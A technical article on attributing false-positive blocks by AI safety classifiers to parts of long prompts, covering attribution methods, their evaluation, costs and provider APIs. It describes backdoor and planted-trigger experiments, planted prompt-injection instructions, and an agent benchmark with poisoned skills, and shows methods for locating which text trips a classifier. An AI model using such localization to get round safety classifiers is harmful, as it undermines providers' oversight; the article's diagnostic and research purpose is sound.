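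Both curves use only the order of the segments, so an attribution that gives *T* and *R* 0.51 and 0.49 does as well as one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Ignoring the sizes of the scores can also penalize a method that spreads small scores over many words, because slight noise reorders them. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* gives this as the reason its own method came second or third on deletion and did slightly worse on insertion. The problem is real, though it is also a convenient explanation for a disappointing result.

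### Judging a removal method by a removal test

One common test removes each segment in turn and checks whether the attribution ranks the segments by how far the classifier's score falls. Zhou and Shah prove that leave-one-out gets a perfect result on this test, because the test repeats the leave-one-out calculation. Leave-one-out would also get a perfect result in case 1, where it gives each trigger only 0.1.

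Comprehensiveness and the two curves remove several segments at once, so leave-one-out won't necessarily score best. But any method based on removing text has an advantage over one based on gradients or attention, especially if the test replaces missing text the same way the method does. Checking whether the values add up to the total rise in the score has a similar problem because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, methods built to satisfy that property pass automatically.

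Zhou and Shah go further, arguing that if a test measures the quality of an explanation, one might as well search for the explanation that scores best on it. Their search scored 0.74 on comprehensiveness for short film-review sentences, compared with 0.68 for LIME, 0.61 for SHAP and 0.51 for leave-one-out. It also did well on average on tests it hadn't optimized, and was competitive when the true cause was known, so they recommend using it. They also note that one can design a test that any given method will win, such as similarity to that method's own output. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, are more pessimistic and urge researchers to stop trying to improve results on unreliable tests.

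The circularity matters little to someone repairing a prompt, because they want to know which removal lifts the block, and a removal test shows exactly that. It matters more when someone uses removal tests to argue that one method reveals a classifier's reasoning better than another. That argument needs evidence from a different kind of test.

### Randomizing the classifier's weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed replacing a trained model's weights with random numbers and explaining the same input again. An explanation that depends on what the model learned should change. The investigator can randomize all the weights at once, work through the network cumulatively, or randomize one layer at a time. A simple measure is the rank correlation between the two sets of token scores:

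*ρ(scores from the trained classifier, scores from the randomized one)*

If an attribution method ranks "influenza" first in the newsletter prompt, and still does so after the guard's weights are randomized, the ranking probably reflects the text or the method rather than the guard's training.

This test would expose a weakness in LEG, a guard that has a prompt head for its verdict and a separate word head for marking words. Randomizing only the prompt head would make the verdicts meaningless, but LEG would still mark exactly the same words because the word head has its own weights.

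Passing a randomization test is weak evidence that an attribution is faithful, because a method that returned random numbers would pass too. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that randomizing a network makes its output less smooth and its gradients noisier, so an explanation may change only because of the noise. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results also depend on the task and data. On images built with two objects, only one of which determined the label, two methods passed, and the test gave no reason to prefer either. The test can rule out a bad method, but it can't confirm that a method ranked the right words first.

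### Planted triggers

If an experimenter plants the cause of a decision, they can check an attribution against it directly. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this as follows:

1. Invent tokens that appear nowhere in the data, and a rule by which they determine the label.
2. Insert them into copies of real examples, label the copies by the rule, and add them to the training data.
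3. Train one classifier with these copies and another without them.
4. Check that the first gets nearly every example with planted tokens right and that the second only guesses.
5. Explain the first classifier's decisions and see whether the planted tokens come out on top.

The fourth step makes the answer known. Classifiers trained with the planted tokens were at least 99.7% accurate on these examples, while those trained without them were right 50% of the time.

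The researchers tried three rules. In the first, one token determined the label. In the second, it did so only if another token was also present, as in case 2. In the third, the order of two tokens determined the label. Their measure, precision, is the share of the *k* highest-ranked tokens that were planted, where *k* is the number planted. These are the results for a BERT classifier that detected toxic comments, the task most like a safety classifier's:

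| Method | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients, mask-token baseline | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

On an older recurrent network, the methods ranked very differently. Gradient-times-input found the single planted token every time, while the length of the gradient found it in only 37% of cases. Success with one planted token also didn't guarantee success with two. A developer choosing a method for an open-weight guard should therefore plant triggers in a copy of that guard, including some that work only in combination.

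A method could do well on planted triggers without using the classifier, by always selecting the strangest token in the text. Planted triggers are also stronger and more compact than natural ones. If the classifier blocks the flu newsletter because of a dozen mildly suspicious words, a method that finds made-up tokens perfectly may still miss most of those words.

Researchers still plant text to compare methods on models newer than BERT and the recurrent network, as in the AttnTrace and PromptLocate experiments.

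*MetaBackdoor* (2026) trained a language model to change its behaviour when the input exceeded a certain length. Integrated gradients had easily found an ordinary planted token, "cf", in another model. For the length trigger, the method gave higher scores to the text around and after the point where the input passed the limit, but no single token stood out. The researchers used the scores only as a clue and changed the input in controlled ways to find the cause. Highlights for a safety classifier that reacts to length or position could be equally misleading, because scores for individual words can't show that the prompt was too long.

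Another kind of controlled experiment tests the attribution methods themselves for bias. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) used models trained on data in which neither particular words nor positions indicated the label. If a method consistently attributes more to certain words or to the beginning of the text on these models, the bias probably comes from the method. A developer could similarly move an unimportant segment around a long agent prompt and check whether its attribution changes while the classifier's score stays the same.

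### When methods disagree

Some developers run several methods and hope that they agree. In 2022, 22 of the 25 data scientists interviewed by Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, said they almost always did this, and 21 had often seen the methods contradict each other. They cared most about whether the top features matched, then about whether those features had the same sign and order. The simplest measure of agreement between methods *A* and *B* is:

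*feature agreement = number of features in both top-k lists / k*

Rank agreement counts a feature only if it has the same position in both lists. For a recurrent network that sorted news by topic, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of six methods. Two lists of the same 11 words would have a rank agreement of zero if one were shifted by one place, so these low scores exaggerate the disagreement. Feature agreement was higher for some pairs, such as 0.61 for gradients and gradient-times-input.

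When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or gave no way to decide between them. Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. In case 1, leave-one-out and the inclusion test give *T* very different scores, and each score is correct for the change it measures. Agreement is also weak evidence that methods are right, since two methods with the same flaw will agree. It is better to test the conflicting explanations. If one method attributes the block to the tool descriptions and another attributes it to the flu report, the developer can remove each separately and see which removal lifts the block.

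### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some popular methods can do no better than guessing when someone uses them to predict how a model will react to a change. The main theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output on a baseline.
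- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's attribution is the one it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both. Suppose someone sees only the attribution and wants to decide between two descriptions of how the output changes when a feature moves slightly, such as "it rises" and "it falls". Specificity is the worst-case chance of correctly keeping the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the worst-case chance of correctly choosing the second. The theorem is:

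*specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity*

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and no rule based on the attribution alone can beat that trade-off.

For example, two classifiers might have a single feature *x*, the strength of "influenza", which is 0 at the baseline and 1 in the real prompt. As *x* increases, the first classifier's score rises steadily from 0 to 0.9. The second classifier's score rises from 0 to 1, then drops back to 0.9 just before *x* reaches 1. Completeness requires an attribution of 0.9 in both, but increasing *x* slightly above 1 raises the first score and may lower the second.

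The proof makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the small range the question is about. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would also work for discrete features with more than a few possible values. Second, the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with piecewise linear behaviour outside it, a condition that ordinary neural networks easily satisfy.

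The theorem therefore applies to integrated gradients on a guard's embeddings when they are used to predict the effect of a small change in those embeddings. It doesn't apply as stated to Shapley values for whole segments, because a segment is either present or absent. Shapley values have a similar problem, though, since *T* has the same Shapley value in both newsletter cases but removing it has very different effects.

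The result is also a worst case over all the models in the set, so a real classifier may behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this with small networks on five data tables and three sets of images. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but not on the images. None of the models processed text. More recently, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's scores for features inside a model with the measured effects of changing the input. Most of the associations disappeared after correcting for the number of comparisons. This task also differs from attributing a block to part of a prompt, but the finding supports the same caution.

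Querying the classifier directly and keeping the individual answers avoids the theorem's limits. KernelSHAP also queries the classifier many times, but it reduces the answers to one number per segment, and the theorem limits what anyone can infer from those numbers. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that if a model's output can't change too abruptly, enough random queries will detect whether the output depends on a feature, with as little error as desired. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 queries detect a dependence more than 90% of the time and never report a false one. A developer considering one particular deletion needs far fewer queries, because they can make the deletion and check the verdict.

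### A benchmark of long agent trajectories

Most of these tests use short texts, but Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, built a benchmark of 1,351 trajectories, which are records of agents at work. Of these, 409 end in an action that serves the user's task, 532 in an unsafe action and 410 in a safety refusal. Each trajectory is a sequence of components, which can be user instructions, the agent's replies, stored memory, configuration, text from skills, or a tool call and its result. In one example, an agent refuses to run a poisoned skill, and the benchmark lists the skill's description as the main cause.

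A language model helped label one main cause for every trajectory. Software then checked that the cause came before the behaviour, a language model reviewed the labels, and failed labels went back for another round. The researchers also mention human review but leave it out of their account of the validation steps. They acknowledge that some trajectories have other plausible explanations. Because the labels come from reading the record rather than changing it, the benchmark mainly measures plausibility.

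The researchers compared two methods. Leave-one-out removes each component and measures how much less likely the behaviour becomes. The incremental method reveals the trajectory one component at a time and measures how much more likely the behaviour becomes at each step. The table gives the share of trajectories in which each method ranked the labelled cause first.

| Behaviour | Leave-one-out | Incremental |
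|---|---|---|
| Action that serves the task | 37% | 62% |
| Unsafe action | 54% | 34% |
| Safety refusal | 70% | 15% |
| – cause immediately before the refusal | 95% | 18% |
| – cause further back | 45% | 13% |

The labelled cause came immediately before the refusal in half of the cases, so always choosing the last component would have been right about 50% of the time. The incremental method was right only 15% of the time, though it usually ranked the cause second when the cause came immediately before the refusal. Leave-one-out did better than always choosing the last component, mostly because it still found many of the causes further back.

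These results are encouraging for removing one component at a time, but they don't directly apply to a classifier's false positives. The agents themselves refused, mostly in tests designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, with no separate classifier involved. The benchmark also allows only one main cause for each refusal, so it can't show whether a method works when there are two redundant triggers. The trajectories are also short by current standards, with a median of 18 components for refusals in the larger of the two source collections.

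### Checking one false positive

A developer with one wrongly blocked prompt doesn't need a benchmark. Suppose a method has named a 400-token flu report in a 20,000-token newsletter prompt. They can check it in four steps:

1. Send the original prompt again, to confirm that the classifier still blocks it.
2. Remove the report and send the rest. The block should lift.
3. Put the report back and remove a random 400-token span from elsewhere. Repeat this with about 19 different spans. The block should usually remain.
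4. If identical prompts get different verdicts, send each version several times and compare how often the classifier blocks it.

The random spans should be as similar to the named one as possible. If the developer removed a whole file, they should remove other whole files of about the same length and handle the missing text the same way every time. If they can see the scores, they should compare how far the score falls as well as the verdicts. For Famulare's blocked "hello!", the control would be to leave the epidemiology servers connected and disconnect others with similarly long descriptions.

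If removing the named span lifts the block and none of the 19 random removals does, the result is unlikely to be luck. A span picked without looking at the verdicts would have at most a 1 in 20 chance of being the only one that works. This calculation doesn't hold if the developer found the span by searching for a removal that lifts the block, since the span was then chosen because removing it works. The random removals still show how unusual it is for an edit of that size to work. If half of those removals also lift the block, the prompt was probably close to the threshold, or the classifier reacts to missing text in general.

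Repetition matters most when the judge's answers vary. Ten blocks in ten attempts are consistent with a judge that blocks the prompt only about three quarters of the time, so one pass after removing the report would be very weak evidence that the report triggered the block.

An attribution that passes identifies text whose removal lifts this block, in this prompt, with the current classifier. Other removals may also work. In case 2, removing the tool descriptions would lift the block too, as would removing a random span that included them. Passing also doesn't show which property of the report mattered. To test whether it was the vocabulary, the developer can replace the report with one of the same length and format on another harmless subject, such as library opening hours.

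If the classifier blocks the prompt even after the second step, the report may still be one of several triggers, as in case 1. The developer can then run the inclusion test on the report and, if the classifier blocks it, search the rest of the prompt for another trigger.

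## What attribution costs on a long prompt

Checking one attribution with 19 random removals requires sending nearly the whole prompt 21 times. For the 20,000-token newsletter prompt, that is about 410,000 tokens. Agent prompts can be several times longer, and some methods need far more tests than this check.

### One prompt in 40 segments

For a prompt of 100,000 tokens split into 40 equal segments, the table shows how much text the classifier has to process after its original verdict. We assume that each test contains only the segments being tested, and that a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes.

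| Method | Tests | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| Window scores | None | 0 |
| Halving, one trigger | About 6 | About 100,000 |
| Inclusion test | 40 | 100,000 |
| Gradient-times-input | 1 forward and backward pass | Equivalent of 300,000 |
| Leave-one-out, reusing the unchanged beginning | 40 | 1.95 million |
| 64 random removals of half the segments | 64 | 3.2 million |
| Leave-one-out | 40 | 3.9 million |
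| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward and backward passes | Equivalent of 15 million |
| Shapley values, 20 random orders | 780 | 39 million |
| Exact Shapley values | 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion | About 55 quadrillion |

Window scores need no extra computation because the provider has already computed them to reach the verdict. Halving takes little compute because each test is half as long as the one before. The figure of six tests applies when there is exactly one trigger, because if the classifier allows one half, the trigger must then be in the other. Testing the other half as well would at most double the compute. With several triggers, ddmin could need up to 1,720 tests.

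The 50 steps of integrated gradients take as much compute as 150 forward passes. This figure uses an estimate from training, that a backward pass takes twice the compute of a forward pass. About half of that backward pass computes gradients for the weights, which attribution doesn't need, so software that skips them could reduce the total to about 100 forward passes.

Counting tokens overestimates how much computation a short test needs relative to a full pass. Attention relates each token to all the earlier ones, so its computation grows with the square of the prompt's length. In a guard built on Llama 3.1 8B, attention would take roughly 60% of the computation at 100,000 tokens, so a test on half the prompt would need only about a third as much computation as a full pass.

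This extra computation matters to a provider that wants to explain every block. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* notes that a guard already adds delay and expense to every request it screens. Leave-one-out takes as much computation as 39 more passes over the prompt. If the provider blocks one request in 100, using leave-one-out on every blocked request would increase the classifier's total computation by about 39%, while halving would add about 1%.

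### Measured times

*TracLLM* measured running times on stories averaging 18,409 words, which are longer than the texts in AttnTrace's experiment. The experiment was otherwise of the same kind, with an instruction planted five times among 100-word passages. The researchers used a server with four A100 graphics cards.

| Method | Seconds per answer | Named passages that contained planted text |
|---|---|---|
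| Inclusion test | 5 | 95% |
| Gradient | 11 | 5% |
| Leave-one-out | 464 | 21% |
| TracLLM | 645 | 96% |
| ContextCite, 500 removals | 648 | 78% |
| Shapley values, 5 orders | 1,043 | 71% |
| Shapley values, 20 orders | 4,280 | 93% |

The inclusion test was 86 times faster than leave-one-out and far more accurate, but the experiment favored it because each planted instruction could produce the answer alone. In another experiment, where two planted passages had to work together, the inclusion test found only 14% of the planted passages, compared with 95% for TracLLM. A developer can still reasonably start with the inclusion test because it takes so little compute.

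Cutting the number of sampled orders from 20 to 5 made the Shapley method four times faster, but the share of correct passages fell from 93% to 71%.

### Cheaper versions of leave-one-out

In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) combined several shortcuts for approximating leave-one-out and tested them on language models, mainly Llama 3.1 70B, that answered questions about a supplied text. The first two columns of figures below apply their compute formulas to the 40-segment prompt, counting a token processed by a model one tenth the size as a tenth of a token.

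| Shortcut | Tokens | Speed-up | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caching the unchanged beginning | 1.95 million | 2 | 1.6 times faster, with nearly identical results |
| Coarse-to-fine: score 8 groups, keep 2 | 925,000 | 4.2 | Paragraph scores correlated at 0.97 with the sum of their sentences' scores |
| Pruning: a small model picks 10 segments, the large model scores them | 615,000 | 6.3 | An 8-billion-parameter model kept 85% of the most influential sentences |
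| Using only a model one tenth the size | 390,000 | 10 | Scores correlated at 0.94 with the large model's for an 8-billion-parameter model, and at 0.88 for a 1-billion one |

Caching works because most language models process text from left to right. When the developer removes segment 30, the model's calculations for segments 1 to 29 stay the same, so it can reuse them. The model has to process 39 segments again after the developer removes the first one, but none after the last. The only loss in accuracy comes from rounding. An encoder that reads in both directions can't reuse calculations this way. Caching saves only about a third of the attention computation, since the model still has to reprocess the later tokens, which attend to the most text.

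PromptLocate's search benefits even more from caching because it tests longer and shorter openings of the same prompt. With caching, a guard that processes text from left to right would process each segment at most once while looking for the first trigger.

Coarse-to-fine search removes whole groups of segments first, then tests individual segments only in the groups that affected the score most. In the 40-segment example, removing each of the eight groups from the full prompt takes 700,000 tokens. The search then discards six groups and removes the ten remaining segments one at a time from the 25,000-token prompt that is left, which takes another 225,000. The second stage therefore measures each segment's effect on the shortened prompt's score, and the discarded text may have been diluting a trigger. Testing those ten segments in the full prompt would avoid this problem but take 975,000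 tokens instead of 225,000.

This shortcut, like any search that applies leave-one-out to groups, can also discard the right group in case 1. But if both triggers are in the same group, removing that group reveals an effect that ordinary leave-one-out would miss.

TracLLM avoids most of this problem by calculating Shapley values for groups of segments. It keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring groups, splits each in two and repeats this until it reaches single segments. Scoring all the segments of the 40-segment prompt directly would take 39 million tokens. With 20 random orders at each stage, TracLLM would take about 6 million if it kept two groups each time and about 17 million if it kept five. The saving grows with the number of segments. For contexts of 40,000 words, or 400 segments, *TracLLM* reports that ordinary Shapley values took 18 times as long as its method, though this comes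 from a single example.

A small model can stand in for a large one if both react to the same text. Liu and colleagues found that the approximation was somewhat worse when the small model came from a different family. Two safety classifiers may differ more than two general models do, especially in their false positives. Pruning reduces the resulting error because the large model makes the final measurements, but it can't recover a segment that the small model has discarded. In the experiment, the small model discarded 15% of the influential sentences when it kept ten out of about 41.

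Together, the shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, and at that speed agreement with the sentences people had marked as important fell by only 10%. But that agreement measures plausibility, and the average contexts were only about 1,200 to 4,100 tokens long. Usually only a few sentences mattered to the answer, which makes discarding the rest fairly safe. A guard triggered by mildly suspicious content in each of 30 segments would be a much harder case.

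### Memory for gradients

Computing gradients takes few passes but a lot of memory, because the backward pass uses stored values from the forward pass. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each represents a token by 4,096 numbers. At two bytes per number, storing just the inputs to every layer takes about 26 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens. Storing everything that an ordinary backward pass uses could take several hundred gigabytes. A forward pass alone needs about 13 gigabytes for its cache, plus 16 for the model's weights.

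The usual remedy is checkpointing, in which the software stores only the inputs to each layer and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. A guard of this size should then fit on one 80-gigabyte card. The recomputation adds roughly one forward pass per step, which raises the total for integrated gradients from 150 passes to about 200. The software can run the 50 steps one after another, so they don't need 50 times the memory.

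Attention weights can take even more space. Storing all of them for 100,000 tokens would take about 640 gigabytes per layer, so efficient software computes them in pieces and discards them. This makes attention rollout hard to run, because it needs the full set. AttnTrace needs only the attention from the response to the prompt, a tiny fraction of the total.

### What an outside developer pays

Outside developers can't send text directly to Anthropic's classifiers, so each test is a full request to the main model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, down from $10 for Fable 5.1. At the Fable 5.1 price, and if Anthropic billed every test, halving and the inclusion test would each cost about $1 on the 40-segment prompt, leave-one-out would cost $39, and Shapley values from 20 orders would cost $390. When the classifier allows a test, the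 developer also pays for the reply, but can cap its length.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, the company charges for a test refused before any output if the refusal's category is biology, the development of competing AI models, or attempts to extract the model's reasoning. It does not charge for such a refusal if the category is cybersecurity or "general harms", or if no category is given. If the classifier blocks a reply partway through, the developer pays for the input and the output so far, whatever the category.

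Anthropic says it charges to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and because it measured few false positives in these three categories as of September 2026. As recently as June, Bricken and colleagues told developers that input tokens were free whenever a classifier blocked a request before any output. Anthropic warns that the list of billed categories may change again.

Leave-one-out therefore costs the full $39 for a flu newsletter that Anthropic's biology classifier wrongly blocks. If a cybersecurity classifier had blocked a prompt of the same length because of one segment, 39 of the 40 tests would end in a free refusal, and the developer would pay about $1 for the one that passed. Checking an answer can cost more than finding it, because the control with 19 random removals would cost about $20 on this prompt in a billed category, compared with $1 for the halving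 search.

Caching helps less here than on the developer's own machine. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains that the cache covers the tool definitions, then the system prompt, then the messages, and that a change to one part invalidates everything after it. Removing a tool description can therefore invalidate the whole cache. Developers can also mark only four points up to which the service stores text. At the cache rates in Anthropic's *Pricing*, marks after segments 10, 20 and 30 would reduce the cost of leave-one-out from $39 to about $25. But the service stores text only once a response begins, so a request refused before any output may leave nothing to reuse.

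Sending the tests as a batch saves money more dependably, since Anthropic charges half price for batches. Batching suits leave-one-out better than halving, because the developer knows all 40 leave-one-out tests in advance, while each halving test depends on the previous verdict.

Every refusal also counts against the developer's rate limits, even when it is free. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists a limit of 500,000 input tokens a minute for Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 combined on the lowest standard tier, not counting text read from the cache. At that rate, leave-one-out would take about 8 minutes, and Shapley values from 20 orders would take about 78 minutes. The Shapley run would also use most of that tier's $500 monthly spending cap.

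A sudden burst of tests can exceed a separate limit on how fast usage may grow. The service then returns an error, whereas a classifier's refusal arrives as a normal response marked "refusal". A script that counts every failed request as a block would wrongly identify the segments it was testing as triggers.

### When another model answers the test

Many developers set up a fallback, so that another model answers when a classifier blocks the first. This can make a removal test look successful when it wasn't. For about an hour after a conversation falls back, Anthropic's service may send later requests in that conversation to the model that answered, without trying the original one, if those requests also have fallback switched on.

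Suppose the classifier on Fable 5.1 blocks the newsletter prompt and Opus 4.8 answers instead. The developer removes the opening hours from the last message and sends the prompt again. They get an answer and conclude that the opening hours triggered the block, but the request may never have reached Fable 5.1. The response also lacks the usual marker of a switch, because no model declined this request. The service recognises a conversation by its beginning, so edits near the end are probably the most likely to cause this mistake.

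The simplest solution is to switch fallback off for the tests, since it affects only requests that enable it. Anthropic's software libraries can also keep a conversation on the fallback model, so the tests should use a separate client without that feature. Developers who leave fallback on should check the response's record of which models ran. They will also pay for the fallback model's answers, although Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a refund that offsets the cost of rebuilding the cache on that model.

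In Anthropic's own apps, a conversation stays on the less capable model after a switch unless the user changes it back, according to the Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 version of Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. Someone who disconnects a tool server in Claude Code and types "hello!" again in the same session may therefore be testing the wrong model. Before each test, they should turn off automatic switching, start a new session and select the original model. They should also run all the tests from one account, because Anthropic is starting to consider an account's trustworthiness, and the same prompt might get a different verdict from a colleague's account.

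## What developers are told when a prompt is blocked

Most of these tests would be unnecessary if the response to a blocked request included the trigger's position. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents a field for this in blocks on its main models. Developers can run separate screening services on their own prompts, and some of these return exact positions, but mainly for personal data and links. For subjects like violence, developers usually get a category and perhaps a score for the screened text as a whole.

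### Blocks on the main model

When a classifier blocks a request to one of Anthropic's recent models, the API returns a normal response marked as a refusal, with two fields for the reason. One contains a policy category: cybersecurity, biology, development of competing AI models, extraction of the model's reasoning, or general harms. The category also affects whether Anthropic bills for the request. The other field contains an explanation, but the example in Anthropic's documentation only restates the category: "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." Anthropic warns that the wording may change, so software should display it, not interpret it. Both fields stay null if the refusal doesn't fit a named category.

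A category narrows the search a little. If the flu newsletter's prompt is blocked for biology, the developer can test the flu report before the style guide. If it is blocked for cybersecurity, the tool descriptions are a better place to start.

Anthropic's most specific guidance concerns requests for the model's private reasoning. Anthropic advises developers to check system prompts, skills and tool descriptions, and lists typical causes, such as a scratchpad that the model must fill in before answering or a "reasoning" field in a tool's input. Developers can look for such wording with a text search, without sending any test requests. If a reworded request still fails, Anthropic advises contacting support with the request's ID.

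Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* says that after any refusal, the developer must remove or rephrase the turn that triggered it, or clear the conversation history. Developers can only remove or rephrase the turn if they know which one it was. Anthropic's sample code clears the history by deleting every message. That is tolerable in a chat, but an agent halfway through a task would lose its work. Deleting the messages also won't help if the trigger is in the system prompt or the tool definitions, as Famulare suspected in his case, because the software sends those again with the next message.

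In June, Bricken and colleagues wrote that a block by a classifier and a refusal by the model were both labelled "refusal". Anthropic now lists the model's own refusals as ordinary text responses.

OpenAI's model API seems to return less information. In August 2025, a user posted a full error message on OpenAI's developer forum, in the thread *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy*. The message contained the code "invalid_prompt", a suggestion to try a different prompt, and a null value in the field that normally identifies a faulty parameter. OpenAI may have changed the message since then.

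Another code, "cyber_policy", can concern the account instead of a single prompt. OpenAI returns it after temporarily revoking access to a model because of suspicious cybersecurity activity. Removing segments then can't show which one triggered the classifier, since a harmless prompt would presumably fail too. If the developer hasn't given OpenAI a separate identifier for each end user, the whole organisation may lose access.

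OpenAI also holds back some replies while it runs extra checks. If a check fails, OpenAI stops the request and the user sees no text. A notice about such a check doesn't by itself mean that OpenAI has found a violation, according to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*.

### What the screening services return

A developer can call a screening service before or after the main model. These services run their own classifiers, so their results explain blocks that the developer's software makes based on those results, but not blocks by Anthropic or OpenAI.

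Bedrock Guardrails, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, has two relevant interfaces. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) describes the older one, which returns the matched text for word lists, personal data and search patterns. For harmful content it returns only a category and a confidence level, and for subjects the developer has banned, only the subject's name. In one of AWS's examples, a guardrail blocks a question about investing for retirement and returns the topic "Fiduciary Advice" as the reason.

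The newer interface, which AWS introduced in June 2026 (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*), returns numeric scores. According to *InvokeGuardrailChecks*, it also gives start and end positions for personal data, but not for harmful content or prompt attacks.

Google Cloud's Model Armor similarly returns a *SanitizationResult* that lists the positions of sensitive data and malicious links. For harmful content and jailbreaks, it gives only the match result and a confidence level.

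Microsoft's Prompt Shields checks for prompt attacks and returns true or false for the user's prompt and for each document submitted with it. OpenAI's moderation model covers harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence. It returns a flag and a score for each category, and can do so separately for a model's input and output.

Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores online comments for qualities such as toxicity. Google's interface definition shows that it can score individual parts of a text, which no other learned classifier covered here can do. But it will stop working after December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no help with moving to another service. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) discusses what the closure means for researchers who used the API as a measuring tool.

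The table runs from the most precise location to the least.

| Location | Service and what it checks for | What it returns | Still offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character range | Model Armor: sensitive data, malicious links | Start and end positions | Yes |
| Character range | Bedrock, newer interface: personal data | Start and end positions, message and block numbers, confidence score | Yes |
| Span, often a sentence | Perspective: toxicity and similar qualities | A score for each span, with its start and end | Until December 31, 2026 |
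| Phrase, but not which copy | Bedrock, older interface: word lists, personal data, patterns | The matched text | Yes |
| Document | Prompt Shields: prompt attacks | True or false for the user's prompt and each document | Yes |
| Input or output | OpenAI moderation with a model request: harmful content | A flag, categories and scores for each | Yes |
| All the text screened | Bedrock, newer interface: harmful content, prompt attacks | Category and score from 0 to 1 | Yes |
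| All the text screened | Bedrock, older interface: harmful content, banned topics | Category and confidence level, or the topic's name | Yes |
| All the text screened | Model Armor: harmful content, jailbreaks | Match and confidence level | Yes |
| Whole request | Anthropic's classifiers | Category and explanation, either of which can be null | Yes |
| Whole request | OpenAI's model API | Error code, sometimes with a generic message | Yes |

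A numeric score makes up for some of the missing detail, because the developer can remove segments of the prompt and measure how far the score falls. Bedrock's newer interface and OpenAI's moderation model both return numeric scores. Bedrock's older interface has only four confidence levels, so a fall from 0.92 to 0.61 might not show up. Prompt Shields returns only verdicts, so the developer would have to use a search such as ddmin.

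Services also differ in which parts of an agent's prompt they check. OpenAI's moderation of model requests covers the arguments and results of tool calls, but not tool names, descriptions or schemas, so it could not have flagged the names of Famulare's epidemiology servers, whatever categories of content it screens for.

### Why a word list can return the match

A word-list filter has to locate a banned phrase in the text before it can block a prompt. The match is also a faithful explanation of the block, because any banned phrase is enough to trigger the filter and removing every match lifts the block. For instance, a developer whose company has banned a competitor's name needs no further tests once the filter returns that name.

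Personal-data filters also show where in the text they found a match, because their task is to label stretches of text. In the phrase "I am 40 years old", AWS's filter labels "40 years" as an age. It labels a full street address but not a city's name alone. If the newsletter agent's list of clinics triggers this filter, the response will contain the clinics' addresses, so the developer can see at once that they aren't home addresses. The labelled words may not be the whole cause, though. The unlabelled word "old" probably helped the filter recognise "40 years" as an age.

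A typical content filter produces one score from the whole text. Every word may have affected that score, and the calculation doesn't identify a particular phrase. To show which part of the text triggered the filter, the provider would have to score sections of the text separately, train the classifier to mark words, or apply an attribution method to it. Google's Perspective can return scores for individual spans, but only when the underlying model supports them. It also returns a separate score for the whole comment, so the highest-scoring span isn't necessarily what produced the overall score.

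Even an exact match doesn't show which copy of a repeated phrase the filter found. Capitalization can also differ. In AWS's sample response, the match is "ZAID" but the text contains "Zaid", so software searching for the match should ignore case. Positions avoid both problems, but the developer's software must count characters the same way as the service. Google Cloud returns two counts, one in which an emoji is four bytes and another in which it is one character, while Perspective would count it as two units.

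The list of matches may be incomplete too. Google Cloud and AWS include a field that shows whether the service has cut the list short, which Google attributes to large inputs or limits on computing resources. A developer who removes every listed match from a long prompt should check that field before concluding that something else caused the block.

### Screening each source separately

The agent's software tracks which text came from which source, so submitting the sources separately shows which one triggered the classifier, even when the classifier returns no positions. Prompt Shields can check them separately in one call. Suppose the newsletter agent submits the user's message as the prompt, and the style guide and flu report as two documents. If the style guide contains the instruction "ignore all previous versions of this guide", Prompt Shields might mistake it for an attack and return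 true for that document alone. This is the inclusion test, since the service classifies each document by itself.

With the other services, the developer can make a separate call for each source. According to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, developers can run the checks before the agent uses a tool and again after the tool returns a result. Separate calls matter because when a developer submits a whole conversation at once, only the personal-data results identify the message they came from. AWS's *Concepts* lists three roles for a message: system, user and assistant. A tool's result must be submitted under one of these roles, so the developer's own software has to keep track of where it came from. OpenAI's moderation model returns one result for each text in a list, according to CometAPI, a reseller.

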